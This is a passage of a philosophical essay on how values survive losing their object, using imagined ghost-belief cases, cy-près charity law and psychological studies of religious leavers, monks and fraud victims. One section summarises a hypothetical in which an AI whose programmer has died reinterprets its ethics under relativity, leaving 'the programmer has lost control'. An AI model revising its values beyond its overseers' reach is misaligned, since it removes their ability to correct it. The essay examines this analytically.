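The correlation must be robust, and in Bao's case it holds only while nobody tries to exploit it. While he believes in ghosts, he thinks they are content in exactly the mild years, so a weather report seems to track their contentment perfectly. But suppose a helper relies on this and gives the family irrigation and quieter bedrooms. The harvest and the family's sleep will improve, but Bao can reasonably say that this did nothing for the ghosts.

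Demski's test is only as reliable as the beliefs of the person who applies it. If Bao trusts a fraudulent medium, he believes the medium tracks the ghosts' moods, so a machine that copied the medium would pass the test. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. He argues that hidden variables may not exist objectively, so people have to decide what would count as a more accurate model of them. This is reasonable for depression, because patients can check a theory against how they feel and whether treatment works, but Bao has no similar way to check the medium's claims.

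Once Bao learns that there are no ghosts, he will stop believing that anyone's estimate tracks the ghosts' contentment. A helper that followed Demski's test would then have to tell Bao that it could not do what he had asked and find out what he wanted now, rather than quietly start working for mild weather as the closest match.

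## Choosing among several replacements for a missing object

Bao may not know what he wants now, and someone whose whole moral code rests on ghosts is even less likely to know. Hoa lives in the community that Demski imagined, where people appeal to ancestral ghosts to justify even being honest and not murdering relatives. She has just learned that ghosts don't exist, and she has to make a decision about a field.

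Her great-grandfather told the family never to sell it. A neighbour has now offered a good price, and the money would pay for an operation for Hoa's elderly aunt, schooling for the family's children, or a fund for the yearly feast at the shrine. A month ago, Hoa would have asked what the ghosts wanted.

The responses that Demski suggested for someone in Hoa's position leave her with different problems. If she gives up everything the ghosts justified, she doesn't need a replacement for them, but she loses her reason to be honest unless she already had another. If she keeps everything and drops the justification, the ban on selling the field has the same standing as the ban on murder, because both were rules for pleasing the ghosts. If she corrects only the values that the belief had warped, she needs a way to identify them, which a replacement for the ghosts could provide. For example, if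 pleasing the ghosts was really a way of looking after the family, a rule that harms the family is warped.

Demski also mentioned a fourth response in a reply to a reader who saw no crisis in the ghost example. Hoa could keep all her values but understand "making ancestors happy" in a more abstract way that doesn't require the ancestors to be around. She would then have to decide what the phrase will mean from now on.

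At least four replacements seem worth considering, and each recommends a different use of the field:

| Replacement for the ghosts' happiness | What Hoa does with the field |
|---|---|
| The wishes the dead had while alive | Keeps it |
| The survival of the family line | Sells it and pays for the children's schooling |
| The welfare of living elders | Sells it and pays for her aunt's operation |
| The ritual itself | Sells it and pays for the feast |

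On most days Hoa would hardly need to choose whether to serve the dead's wishes, the family line or the elders, because each gives her reason to be honest and not to kill her cousins. She does have to choose when she responds to the neighbour's offer.

### Filling the old role

One way to choose is to pick the candidate closest to what people thought the ghosts were. David Lewis took a similar approach to value itself in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), where he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He knew that this might not give people everything they expect from values. Many people think that what is valuable doesn't depend on how humans happen to be disposed, and Lewis admitted that his theory came uncomfortably close to implying that it does.

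Lewis answered that, strictly speaking, a name applies only to something that deserves it perfectly, so there may be no values. Loosely speaking, it can apply to something that deserves it imperfectly. He thought that how people describe this situation depends mainly on temperament. Some will announce that there are no values, while others will calmly say that value, like simultaneity, is not quite what we thought. Lewis preferred the second description.

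To apply this approach to the ghosts, suppose that Hoa's neighbours believed five main things about them. The ghosts were the particular people who had died, and what the living did could make things go better or worse for them. They had feelings, they noticed wrongs that no living person saw, and pleasing them required honesty and hard work. Hoa can check how many of these features each candidate shares:

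| Feature | Wishes of the dead | Family line | Living elders | Ritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the particular people who died | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can go better or worse today | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has feelings | No | No | Yes | No |
| Notices wrongs that no living person sees | No | No | No | No |
| Calls for honesty and hard work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

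The wishes of the dead and the living elders tie at three features each. If Hoa counts the connection to particular dead people twice, the wishes score higher, 4 to 3. If she counts feelings twice instead, the elders lead by the same margin. She can't get the weights from the villagers' beliefs, because the villagers thought the ghosts had all five features and never had to choose among them. It is also unclear how high a score a replacement needs. If three features are enough, both candidates qualify. If four are needed, Hoa should conclude that nothing can replace the ghosts.

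Another weakness of relying on the wishes of the dead is that the dead believed in ghosts too. Suppose Hoa's great-grandfather wanted to keep the field because he thought his own grandfather's ghost walked there, and wanted a yearly feast because he expected to be hungry. Both wishes rested on a belief in ghosts, which Hoa has just given up. To serve him well, she would have to work out what he would have wanted if he had known the truth, and she doesn't yet know what she wants now that she knows it.

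### Causes and counterfactuals

Hoa could instead look for whatever caused the experiences that people attributed to ghosts. This approach works well for heat, where it leads to moving particles. Hoa used to feel watched when she was tempted to lie, probably because of the elders who scolded her as a child. She also felt calm after leaving rice at the shrine, which may have come from the ritual itself, with its incense and quiet company. The replacement she finds therefore depends on which experience she starts with.

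It also depends on how far back she traces the causes. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how a practical need can become a value. People need to deter antisocial behaviour, and they feel angry when someone wrongs them. They come to believe that there is an essence called justice and that unavenged crimes put the world out of balance. Finally, they hold that wrongdoers must suffer whether or not this prevents future crimes.

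A similar history of Hoa's moral code might begin with relatives who needed to trust one another. They felt ashamed when their elders caught them lying, came to believe in ghosts who disapproved of liars, and ended up wanting to please the ghosts for their own sake. Hoa would replace the ghosts with the elders if she traced her code back to the shame, but with something closer to the survival of the family if she traced it back to the need for trust.

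Going back to a value's origin to choose a replacement is risky. Someone who thinks wrongdoers must suffer even when this prevents no crime has already rejected deterrence as the point of punishment. Telling them that they really value deterrence would confuse the origin of their value with its content. Similarly, Allport's sailor first went to sea for wages but came to value the sea itself, so offering him wages to stay ashore would not work.

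Another test is to ask, as Yudkowsky does, what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth. Unlike rewinding, this works for someone who had no relevant feelings before the mistaken theory. Had Hoa grown up in a village without ghosts, she would almost certainly still have loved her aunt and wanted the children to do well, but she would probably not have cared about leaving rice at a shrine. Her great-grandfather's instruction is harder to judge. Many people who don't believe in ghosts respect the wishes of the dead, but a man who had never believed in ghosts might not have given that instruction.

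As with Bao, the answer depends on how much of Hoa's upbringing stays the same. She has loved the feast since she was small, and it would be strange for her to give it up just because a woman with a different childhood would not have missed it.

### What Hoa would endorse

Lewis's definition of value suggests leaving the choice to Hoa, provided she makes it under good conditions. By "valuing" something, Lewis meant wanting to want it, and his ideal conditions were the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Hoa would imagine in detail keeping the field while her aunt stays in pain, and then paying for the operation and walking past the neighbour's crops on her great-grandfather's land. She would notice which of these she wants to want.

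Any of the four candidates could pass this test, including the ritual, which does badly on the other tests. Hoa may realise that the feast is the only day of the year when the whole family meets, and that she cares about it more than she had thought. But she doesn't trust her own reactions, which is much of what makes her situation a crisis. She may find everything at the shrine empty soon after losing her belief, and may feel differently a year later. She also can't defer to someone who tracks the ghosts' happiness better than she does, since there is nothing to track.

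Paying for the operation does fairly well by every criterion, but this may be because Hoa already cared about her aunt. If she would have wanted to relieve a relative's pain whatever she believed about ghosts, then her aunt's welfare is a value she would still have after giving up everything that depended on the ghosts, not a replacement for them. She would have a good reason to sell the field, but she still wouldn't know what should replace the ghosts, or whether anything should.

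### Is there a fact to find?

The choice between these criteria resembles a dispute about how words refer to things. On a *descriptive* theory, a word refers to whatever fits most of what speakers believe about it, so we should look for whatever fills the old role. On a *causal-historical* theory, a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they began using the word, even if their beliefs about that thing were badly wrong, so we should look for whatever caused the old experiences.

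The philosopher Stephen Stich examined the consequences of this dispute in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996). He had once sympathized with eliminative materialism, whose defenders argued that the common-sense theory of the mind is badly mistaken, so beliefs and desires don't exist. Stich pointed out that this conclusion doesn't follow without a theory of reference. If "belief" refers to whatever fits the common-sense theory, and nothing does, then there are no beliefs. But people can be wrong about things that exist. Some ancient astronomers thought the stars were fixed to a rotating sphere, and we say they were wrong about the stars, not that there are no stars.

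Stich came to doubt that waiting for philosophers to find the right theory of reference would help. Many different relations connect words to the world, and it is unclear what would make one of them the real relation of reference. He suggested that when scientists abandon a theory, whether they say "there is no such thing" or "it isn't what we thought" may depend partly on personalities and politics.

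If Stich is right, there may be no fact about whether the ghosts of Hoa's ancestors are memories in the minds of the living or do not exist at all. People do say that the dead live on in those who remember them, though calling a ghost a memory sounds strained. Settling the question would not determine what Hoa should value. If "ghost" turned out to refer to a memory, she would still have to decide whether memories deserved the concern she had felt for ghosts.

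Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon tested how ordinary people use such words in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016). They drew on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how the chemist Joseph Priestley used "dephlogisticated air", his name for a gas he had isolated. Kitcher thought that Priestley sometimes used the phrase to refer to oxygen, which he had breathed. At other times Priestley meant air with its phlogiston removed, and then the phrase referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

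In one experiment by Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, participants read about the catoblepas, a beast that medieval writers described as like a bull with scales on its back and a head so heavy that it always hung down. No animal fits the description, but the stories originated in encounters with wildebeest. Participants tended to reject the statement that catoblepas exist but to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest. Since wildebeest exist, these answers conflict if "catoblepas" means the same thing both times. The researchers concluded that such words are ambiguous and that context determines whether speakers use them descriptively or causally.

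Another explanation is that people who accepted "catoblepas are wildebeest" meant only that the stories came from sightings of wildebeest, which they could believe without thinking that the word refers to wildebeest. Even so, the results count against the assumption that everyone uses the same rule for deciding when a mistaken description still refers to something.

Nichols has applied the idea to free will. Suppose people think of free choices as uncaused, but every choice has a cause. One philosopher might say that free will doesn't exist, and another that it exists but people were wrong about what it is like. If the term "free will" is ambiguous, both may be right. Nichols suggests that we can then consider practical consequences when choosing what to say, such as what would happen to punishment or gratitude if people stopped believing in free will.

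Manuel Vargas defends a more definite proposal, called *revisionism*. He thinks that the ordinary concept of free will includes a power that we probably don't have, and that we should change the concept instead of abandoning it. On his account, free will is roughly a capacity to recognise moral considerations and act on them. The practice of praise and blame makes sense because it helps people develop this capacity. Critics object that what Vargas describes is no longer free will. He can reply that we can still use the revised concept for the main purpose of the old one, which was to determine when people deserve praise or blame.

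This is a good reply to someone who valued free will because it made people responsible for what they do, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to be the ultimate source of their own choices. The old concept seemed to offer both, as Hoa's ghosts seemed to offer both a link to the dead and a reason to be honest. Vargas's proposal keeps only responsibility. He argues that responsibility is the more important of the two based on what people need from the concept, not on what the word has always meant.

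*Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a survey of ordinary usage is unlikely to show what moral terms "really mean", partly because people use them to persuade one another. If Hoa asked her family what honouring the ancestors had always meant, the uncle who farms the field would probably say it meant obeying them.

Hoa's decision about the field could still be wrong. Lewis's paper was originally part of a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*, in which Michael Smith argued that an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One possible principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is desirable unless something outweighs it. If this principle is valid, Hoa would be mistaken to see no reason to pay for her aunt's operation. Smith allowed that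 there might be no valid principles of this kind, in which case all judgements about rightness would strictly be false. But he thought people could then revise their idea of rightness instead of giving it up.

Even if Smith's principle is valid, it doesn't identify what should replace the ghosts. It gives Hoa a reason to relieve pain whether or not she ever believed in ghosts. So there may be a fact about what she should do with the field, but no fact about what "making ancestors happy" should now mean.

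### How courts redirect gifts

Judges often have to choose a replacement whether or not there is a fact about which one is right. When someone leaves money to a charity that doesn't exist, an English court may redirect the money under the *cy-près* doctrine, named after a Norman French phrase meaning "as close as possible". The doctrine began in church law. People gave to charity to secure their entry to heaven, and a bishop would redirect a failed gift so that the donor did not lose the benefit. Judges kept the practice but dropped that reason for it.

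In *Re Harwood* (1936), a woman left money to a peace society in Wisbech and to another in Belfast. The Wisbech society existed when she made her will but closed before she died. The Belfast society had apparently never existed. The judge held that the Wisbech gift failed, because she had chosen one particular society and it was gone. But he redirected the Belfast gift, because she seemed to have wanted to support any society there that worked for peace.

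It makes sense that the society that never existed fared better, because someone who names a real society may care about that society in particular. If the society never existed, the donor's description of it is better evidence of what they cared about. Under the modern rule for bodies that never existed, as the High Court summarised it in *Dryden v Young* (2024), the court redirects the gift if it can find a general charitable intention. Otherwise, the money passes as if the will had not mentioned it.

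Hoa's ghosts never existed, so under this rule she would look for a general purpose behind her concern for them. But her great-grandfather was a real person, and she may have wanted him in particular to be happy, rather than ancestral ghosts in general. In that respect he is more like the society in Wisbech, and the court's reasoning would suggest that her concern for him lapses.

In *Dryden*, the judge said that when a gift is to an unincorporated charity, one without a legal identity separate from its members or trustees, a court should start by assuming that the donor wanted to support the charity's work. The court should then look for reasons to think that the gift depended on that particular organisation. The court in *Re Ovey* (1885) found such reasons in a gift to an eye hospital near Hanover Square in London, which had closed about nine years before the donor made the will. It decided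 that the donor wanted to help that hospital and not eye patients in general, so the gift failed.

A recent case shows how strong the assumption can be. Candia Midworth, who bred llamas, left most of an estate worth £1.9 million to whichever of six named animal organisations and campaigns "exist at the date of my death". When she died in 2022, only two still existed in their original form. One of them, a llama charity, argued that the two should share everything. McQuail (2025), the judge in *British Camelids Limited v Brooke Hospital for Animals & Ors*, disagreed, holding that for the unincorporated charities, "exist" referred to their charitable purposes, so newer companies doing the same work could take three of the shares. A wildlife sanctuary had closed without a successor, but its purposes had not ended, so the judge proposed to divide its share among some of the other parties.

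This may well be what Midworth would have wanted, but "exist" is a surprising word to use about a purpose. The judge relied on a legal rule that a gift to an unincorporated charity is a gift for its work. A charity that is a company can own money itself, so a court normally treats a gift to it as a gift to the company. In *Re Finger's Will Trusts* (1972), one will contained gifts to a radium commission and a maternity council, both of which had closed. The commission was unincorporated, so the gift to it survived as a gift for its work. The council was a company, so that gift failed, and the money went to a similar purpose only because the judge found a general charitable intention. The donor probably did not know that the two organisations differed.

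*The Construction of Charitable Gifts* (1975) criticises another common approach. In *Re Faraker* (1912), a woman left £200 to a charity for poor widows in Rotherhithe. Officials had already merged the charity with thirteen others into a fund for the local poor, and the fund's rules didn't mention widows. The court gave the money to the merged fund. The article argues that the court could have kept closer to the donor's intention by reserving the money for widows. A will usually doesn't show whether the donor wanted to support the charity's original purpose or to add to its funds however they were later used. The article says that choosing one of these without evidence can be an "arbitrary assumption".

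Sometimes the choice makes no difference. The will in *Dryden* left money to the Animal Defence Society, a company that had wound up in 1989 and passed its work to a trust. According to WTLR's *Dryden v Young & ors* (2024), the court decided that the will had misdescribed the trust, but added that if this was wrong, a cy-près scheme would have sent the money to the trust anyway. Likewise, Hoa's replacements all lead to the same decision about whether to sell the field to pay a gambling debt.

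When a court needs to choose a new purpose, a statute quoted in the High Court's *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd* (2022) requires it to consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purposes, and the need for purposes that are suitable and effective in current social and economic circumstances. XXIV's *Private Client Update* (2022), a barristers' chambers newsletter, explains that the "spirit" of a gift is its basic intention or substance, rather than its wording or conditions.

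The case concerned a fund that an anonymous donor had started in 1928 with about £500,000. The money was to grow until it could pay off the whole national debt. By 2022 the fund held around £600 million, but the debt was over £2 trillion, so nobody expected the fund to catch up. The Attorney General wanted to use the money to reduce the debt by a tiny fraction. The fund's trustee wanted to make grants to charities, which would arguably do more good. The court chose to reduce the debt. The statute lists the considerations without ranking them, so a judge who gave more weight to effectiveness might have chosen the grants.

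The requirement to consider present circumstances also goes beyond Hoa's four criteria. It allows a court to prefer a purpose that is useful now over one that more closely matches what the donor wanted. This is sensible for public charity, since the donor is dead and other people have to live with the result. Hoa is choosing for herself and can ask what she would endorse. She could reasonably care about usefulness too, but then she would be deciding what to value next as well as interpreting what she valued before.

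### A case with no obvious answer

In most discussions of ontological crises, it is fairly clear what people would want. The robot should go on collecting coins, and the lover of warmth should go on enjoying hot baths. McCluskey's *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a case where McCluskey doesn't know which resolution to want.

A programmer gives a powerful AI a simple version of the *person-affecting view*, on which only people who exist now matter morally. The programmer thinks about time as Newton did, with a single present moment throughout the universe. The AI accepts changes to its ethics only from him, and he dies. Later, people from Earth settle other galaxies, and the AI has to decide which distant people count. It uses a model based on relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about what is happening "now" in a distant place.

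The disagreement grows with distance. If two observers at the same place move at a relative speed *v* along the line to a galaxy at distance *d*, their views of the present moment there differ by approximately

*vd* / *c*²

where *c* is the speed of light. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away and a relative speed of 30 kilometres per second, the difference is about 250 years. Two copies of the AI could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether someone in that galaxy has been born yet and so matters. The Earth's rotation alone can shift the present moment there by several years over half a day, so a distant person could start to matter in the morning and stop by evening.

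McCluskey considers six ways to resolve the problem:

| Resolution | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Use the AI's own frame of reference | Copies disagree, and people repeatedly start and stop mattering |
| Choose one standard frame for everyone | The choice looks arbitrary, and many frames may give strange results |
| Count only people born where light could already have reached the AI | This fits the idea that people aren't real until someone could have observed them, which is probably not why most supporters hold the view |
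| Count everyone except those born where a signal from the AI could arrive | The AI might have to care about vast numbers of distant people's descendants |
| Decide that the view is wrong, and count people equally whenever they are born | The programmer has lost control of the AI's ethics |
| Guess what the programmer would have chosen after giving up the view | The programmer has lost control here too |

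Using the AI's own frame comes closest to the rule the programmer wrote, but it also gives some of the strangest results. The other options depend more on why he adopted the rule. If learning about relativity would have led the programmer to give up the person-affecting view, McCluskey would prefer the AI to guess what the programmer would have chosen. To make the case hard, however, McCluskey stipulates that the programmer would still have reasonably believed that a different option served some of his goals. McCluskey claims only that all six options seem somewhat counterintuitive, not that he has shown any of them to be wrong.

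Reflection may not settle the matter either. When McCluskey thinks in terms of relativity, it seems bizarre to call people real or unreal according to a time coordinate. But McCluskey can switch back to the Newtonian picture, and then the distinction seems reasonable again.

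## What people go on valuing after they lose the belief

McCluskey's moral intuitions about distant people change depending on which picture of time McCluskey uses. Hume thought that passions in general change this easily, yielding without a struggle once someone sees that they rest on a mistake. Bao and Hoa are imaginary, but psychologists have studied real people who left a religion, who follow a doctrine that denies the self, who read arguments against free will, or who fell in love with someone a criminal had invented.

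Many of these people go on caring about what they cared about before. To see why this is hard to interpret, suppose that a researcher visits Bao a year after he learned that there are no ghosts. What the researcher should expect to find depends on what happened to his value:

| What happened to the value | What the researcher should expect |
|---|---|
| It was a means and has lapsed | Bao has stopped going to the shrine and doesn't miss it |
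| It was terminal and has lost its object | Bao wishes there were ghosts, whether or not he still goes |
| It has moved to a replacement | Bao still goes, for the sake of something else that he cares about |
| Only a habit remains | Bao still goes, but wouldn't mind if someone closed the shrine |

Two other explanations are possible. The value may never have depended on the belief, just as thirst never depended on the theory that water is an element. Or Bao may still half believe in ghosts.

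### People who leave a religion

Most of the evidence concerns religion. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren and DeWall, 2020) compared people who had left a religion with current believers and people who had never been religious. In the first study, 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong answered questions about their religious background and concern for others. About 21% had left a religion. On average, they rated themselves as less helpful than believers did, but more helpful than people who had never been religious did. The researchers call what persists after someone leaves a religion *religious residue*.

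A second study, of 1,626 people in the same places, measured behaviour. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Believers gave the most, leavers gave less, and people who had never been religious gave the least. Participants could also volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for another survey, and among those who did, believers offered more time than either of the other groups. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, objects that participants had first answered questions about their religious identity, which may have made believers and leavers more generous than usual. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely, because the participants had answered many other questions too.

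An average that falls between two others can also mislead. Suppose believers give 40% of their payment, people who were never religious give 20%, and leavers give 30%. Every leaver may have become somewhat less generous, or half may give 20% while the other half still give 40%. Those who still give 40% may be people who never stopped believing in God.

This is a real possibility, because people can leave a religion without losing their belief in God. According to Pew Research Center (2024), most Americans with no religious affiliation believe in God or another higher power. *New research shows God-believing 'nones' align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) describes a study by the sociologist Philip Schwadel in which unaffiliated people who believe in God were far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of religious Americans. To test Hume's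 claim, researchers would need to separate people who left a religion but still believe in God from those who left and don't.

Following the same people over time solves some of these problems. Van Tongeren and DeWall's third study used annual surveys of 31,604 New Zealanders from 2009 to 2017. In any given year, people were much more likely to leave their religion and keep volunteering than to leave it and stop. This would be surprising if they had volunteered only to please God. But as Young points out, plenty of non-religious people volunteer too, and being a volunteer may be part of how someone sees themselves whatever they believe. It would also help to know how often people stop volunteering in years when their religion doesn't change.

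Other studies have looked at values directly. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) measured support for five kinds of moral concern, such as care for others and respect for authority, in samples of 312 and 957 people. Leavers again fell between believers and people who had never been religious. A third sample, of 2,071 adolescents and young adults surveyed four times, showed the same pattern, with signs that leavers' resemblance to believers fades over time. Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021) also used repeated surveys in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, and found that leavers stayed closer to believers than to the never religious in how much they valued security, conformity and tradition.

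The result for benevolence was less clear. *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers, reports that leavers and the never religious did not differ significantly on it. Of the three believers who gave to the poor because God commanded it, the one who had come to care about poor people for their own sake should stay benevolent after losing faith. The one who only wanted to obey might look for another authority to respect, or keep a habit of deference. The survey results fit the obedient giver at least as well as the compassionate one.

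*'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021) reports that leavers also valued independence, pleasure and achievement more than people who had never been religious. The researchers speculate that leavers were enjoying freedoms their religion had restricted. If so, the religion may have held back some of their values, which grew stronger after they left.

People who leave may also have been different from the start. In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Harry Hui and colleagues followed 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left their faith within three years. The leavers' values changed much as the stayers' did, except that the leavers came to care more about stimulation. *Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians' church attendance and religious steadfastness* (2015), a related study, found that people's values helped predict who would later leave. Leavers may therefore fall between the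 other two groups because they were never typical believers, rather than because leaving changed them.

Two recent studies found no residue. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples from three countries, with 11,017 people. Adult leavers were more liberal than believers and, in the pooled samples, more liberal than people who had never been religious. Residue would have put leavers between those two groups. In one of the longitudinal samples, leaving a religion predicted a move in a liberal direction.

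The other study, *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), surveyed 1,304 American adults about values such as loyalty to family and deference to superiors. Leavers, believers and the never religious did not differ significantly from one another, so the survey could not show whether leavers fall between the other two groups. Only 20% of leavers said they had ever been deeply committed to their religion, which may be the study's most useful finding. Someone who drifted away from a church they seldom attended has not made a discovery like Bao's.

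Habit and social contact probably explain part of the residue. *No longer religious, but still spending money religiously* reports three studies with a total of 2,214 participants. Leavers were willing to pay more for religious products than people who had never been religious, though less than believers. The difference was statistically associated with taking part in religious rituals and spending time with religious people. This would also explain why residue fades, since leavers tend to lose touch with their old congregations. Researchers could study leavers who move to a town where they know nobody to distinguish habit from a value that has moved to a new object. A habit that depended on familiar surroundings should weaken quickly, while someone who had come to care about the poor would look for a new charity.

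These studies count against the idea that believers value kindness, loyalty and tradition only as ways of pleasing God. They provide much less evidence about believers who loved God for his own sake, as Bao loved his ancestors' ghosts. Giving to charity doesn't show whether a former believer misses God or would be glad to learn that God existed after all.

### Monks who fear the end of a self they deny

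Buddhist philosophers have long argued that people fear death because they wrongly believe in a lasting self, and that giving up this belief should weaken the fear. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction, which closely resembles Hume's, by surveying Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

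The researchers first asked 520 people how connected they felt to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years. They also asked whether each person has a core self that never changes. A larger group of 1,585 people then rated how much various aspects of death frightened them, including "the loss and destruction of the self". These were the average scores:

| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) |
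|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) |

The monks and nuns denied the self most firmly, but they also feared losing it most. The difference in fear was very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations. All 60 who were asked how connected they were to themselves in five years' time gave the lowest possible answer, zero. Yet 95% of them said they coped with the thought of death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same. When the researchers asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer the questions about fear, their answers averaged only 2.23. The monks and nuns were unusually afraid of losing the self, but not of death overall.

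In another task, 1,181 people imagined having a dose of medicine that would extend their own life by six months. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, who might gain much more time from it. Among the monks and nuns, 72% would have kept it even if the stranger stood to gain more than five years, compared with between 26% and 34% in the American and Hindu groups.

Something other than fear could explain this result. The monks and nuns may have thought they would do more good with six months than a random stranger would with five years, in which case they valued the extra time as a means. The researchers suggest replacing the stranger with a fellow Buddhist, which would work like the neighbour's medicine at the shrine. Someone who wanted the time only for the good it would do should be willing to give it to another monk who would do as much good for longer.

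Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monks and nuns hadn't fully lost their belief in a self. When they remember their childhood or imagine next year, those experiences still seem to them to belong to the same person. Their training may have removed only the more abstract belief that a self survives death. They would then face the end of the only self they still believed in, while Christians and Hindus expect theirs to continue. But the monks and nuns reported believing in life after death as much as the other religious groups did. They might expect a next life without feeling that it will be theirs, but the survey didn't measure this.

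Buddhist philosophers similarly distinguish a belief in the self learned from a doctrine, which they think reasoning can remove, from the inborn sense of being a self, which they think only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. If experienced meditators had little fear of losing the self, that would support Hume's claim, provided that "belief" includes the inborn sense as well as what people sincerely say. If they were just as afraid, the fear probably wouldn't depend on any belief about the self, and Johnston's view that ordinary self-concern never needed such a belief would look stronger.

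A defender of Hume could always say that anyone who is still afraid must still hold the false belief. This would make Hume's claim impossible to test, just as Ruthenis made it true by definition that values survive a change of belief. To avoid this, researchers would need a measure of the inborn sense of self that doesn't rely on fear.

The study also can't show what happens when someone gives up the belief, because it compared different groups at one time, and people who enter monasteries may have been more afraid of death to begin with. Still, the fear clearly didn't lapse, as a mere means would, when the doctrine removed its purpose. It also doesn't look like mere habit, which wouldn't lead people to give up five years of a stranger's life.

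### Reading that free will is an illusion

In experiments, researchers can avoid comparing people who already differed by choosing at random whose belief to challenge. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will. These participants were more willing to cheat on a test than those who read a different passage from the same book. If this result is correct, honesty depends partly on believing in free will. Many researchers then looked for similar effects on aggression, helping and punishment.

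Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, analysed 145 such experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will reduced belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), enough to move an average participant to about the 39th percentile of the comparison group. The reduction was 0.38 when researchers measured the belief straight away and 0.21 when they waited until after another task.

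The effects on behaviour were much less certain:

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Effect before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour in general | 23 | 0.33 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 (not significant) |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 (not significant) |

Small experiments tended to find large effects, while large experiments tended to find none. This often happens when researchers are more likely to publish striking results. After Genschow and colleagues corrected for this bias, all four estimates fell to zero, though they warn that the corrections are unreliable with so few experiments. Several attempts to repeat the original cheating result have also failed. In another experiment that Genschow and colleagues cite, professional judges who read a text against free will became more doubtful about free will but judged cases as before.

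Honesty may not depend on believing in free will, but the experiments are a weak test of this. Genschow and colleagues point out that changing people's intentions typically changes their behaviour only about half as much. If the same holds here, a reduction of 0.29 in belief would change behaviour by about 0.15. An experiment would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and these experiments had fewer than 100 on average. Combining the experiments helps, but the uncertainty remains large. Even before correction, the plausible range for the effect on antisocial behaviour ran from 0.11 to 0.55.

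More importantly, the participants became slightly less confident in free will for part of an afternoon, but they did not lose the belief. Bao might also behave much as usual after reading one sceptical article about ghosts. The arguments affected other beliefs too, including the belief that the mind is separate from the body, so even a reliable change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to weaker belief in free will alone. *The role of free will beliefs in social behavior* (St Quinton, Trafimow and Genschow, 2023) likewise describes the effects of such experiments as relatively small and inconsistent.

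Most of these experiments also didn't measure whether participants felt they had lost something they valued. Someone who wants to be the ultimate source of their own choices could despair after reading Crick and still not cheat on a test. A few experiments came closer by asking whether participants found life less meaningful or felt alienated from themselves. Some reported such effects, but there were too few of these experiments for Genschow and colleagues to analyse separately. Researchers could learn more by asking people who have rejected free will for years whether they wish they had it.

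### Grieving for a partner who never existed

Victims of romance fraud lose their belief much more completely. A criminal invents a person, courts someone online as that person, often for months, and asks for money. Victims who discover the fraud learn that the person they loved never existed.

Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan (2016) interviewed victims for *The Online Dating Romance Scam*. Most found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing their money, and many compared it to a death. Hume's account does not lead us to expect this, because these victims began grieving when they learned the truth.

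The interviews also bear on McDaniel and Bradley's idea of a cancelled desire. If a victim's wish for the partner to be happy had been cancelled, like a bet on a race that never took place, there would be little to mourn. The grief looks more like that of someone who wanted such a person to exist, as Bao wanted happy ghosts to exist.

However, the victims also lost things that did exist. Someone really had written to them every morning and asked about their day, and they lost that along with their plans for the future, their trust in their own judgement and often their savings. A person could grieve for all of this without having cared about the partner for the partner's own sake. One way to tell whether a victim had cared in that way would be to ask whether a new and equally attentive partner would make up for the loss. Someone who had mainly wanted company should feel much better, but someone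 who had loved that particular person might not, just as a widow might not feel much better with a new husband. The cases still differ, because a widow can remember a real husband and it is unclear what the victim of a fraud should remember.

Some victims struggled to separate the invented partner from the criminal. This resembles Hoa's choice between looking for whatever fits her beliefs about ghosts and looking for whatever caused her experiences. Nobody fits the description of the partner, but the criminal wrote the messages. A victim who transfers their love to the criminal has found a replacement that is causally connected to the invented partner. This is dangerous, because Whitty and Buchanan found that victims who could not separate the partner from the criminal were at risk of a second fraud.

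These interviews provide no effect size or comparison group, and victims who recovered quickly may have been less likely to take part. They are still the best evidence here that people can go on valuing something after discovering that it never existed, because the discovery is sudden and few victims can doubt it for long.

### Asking before the belief goes

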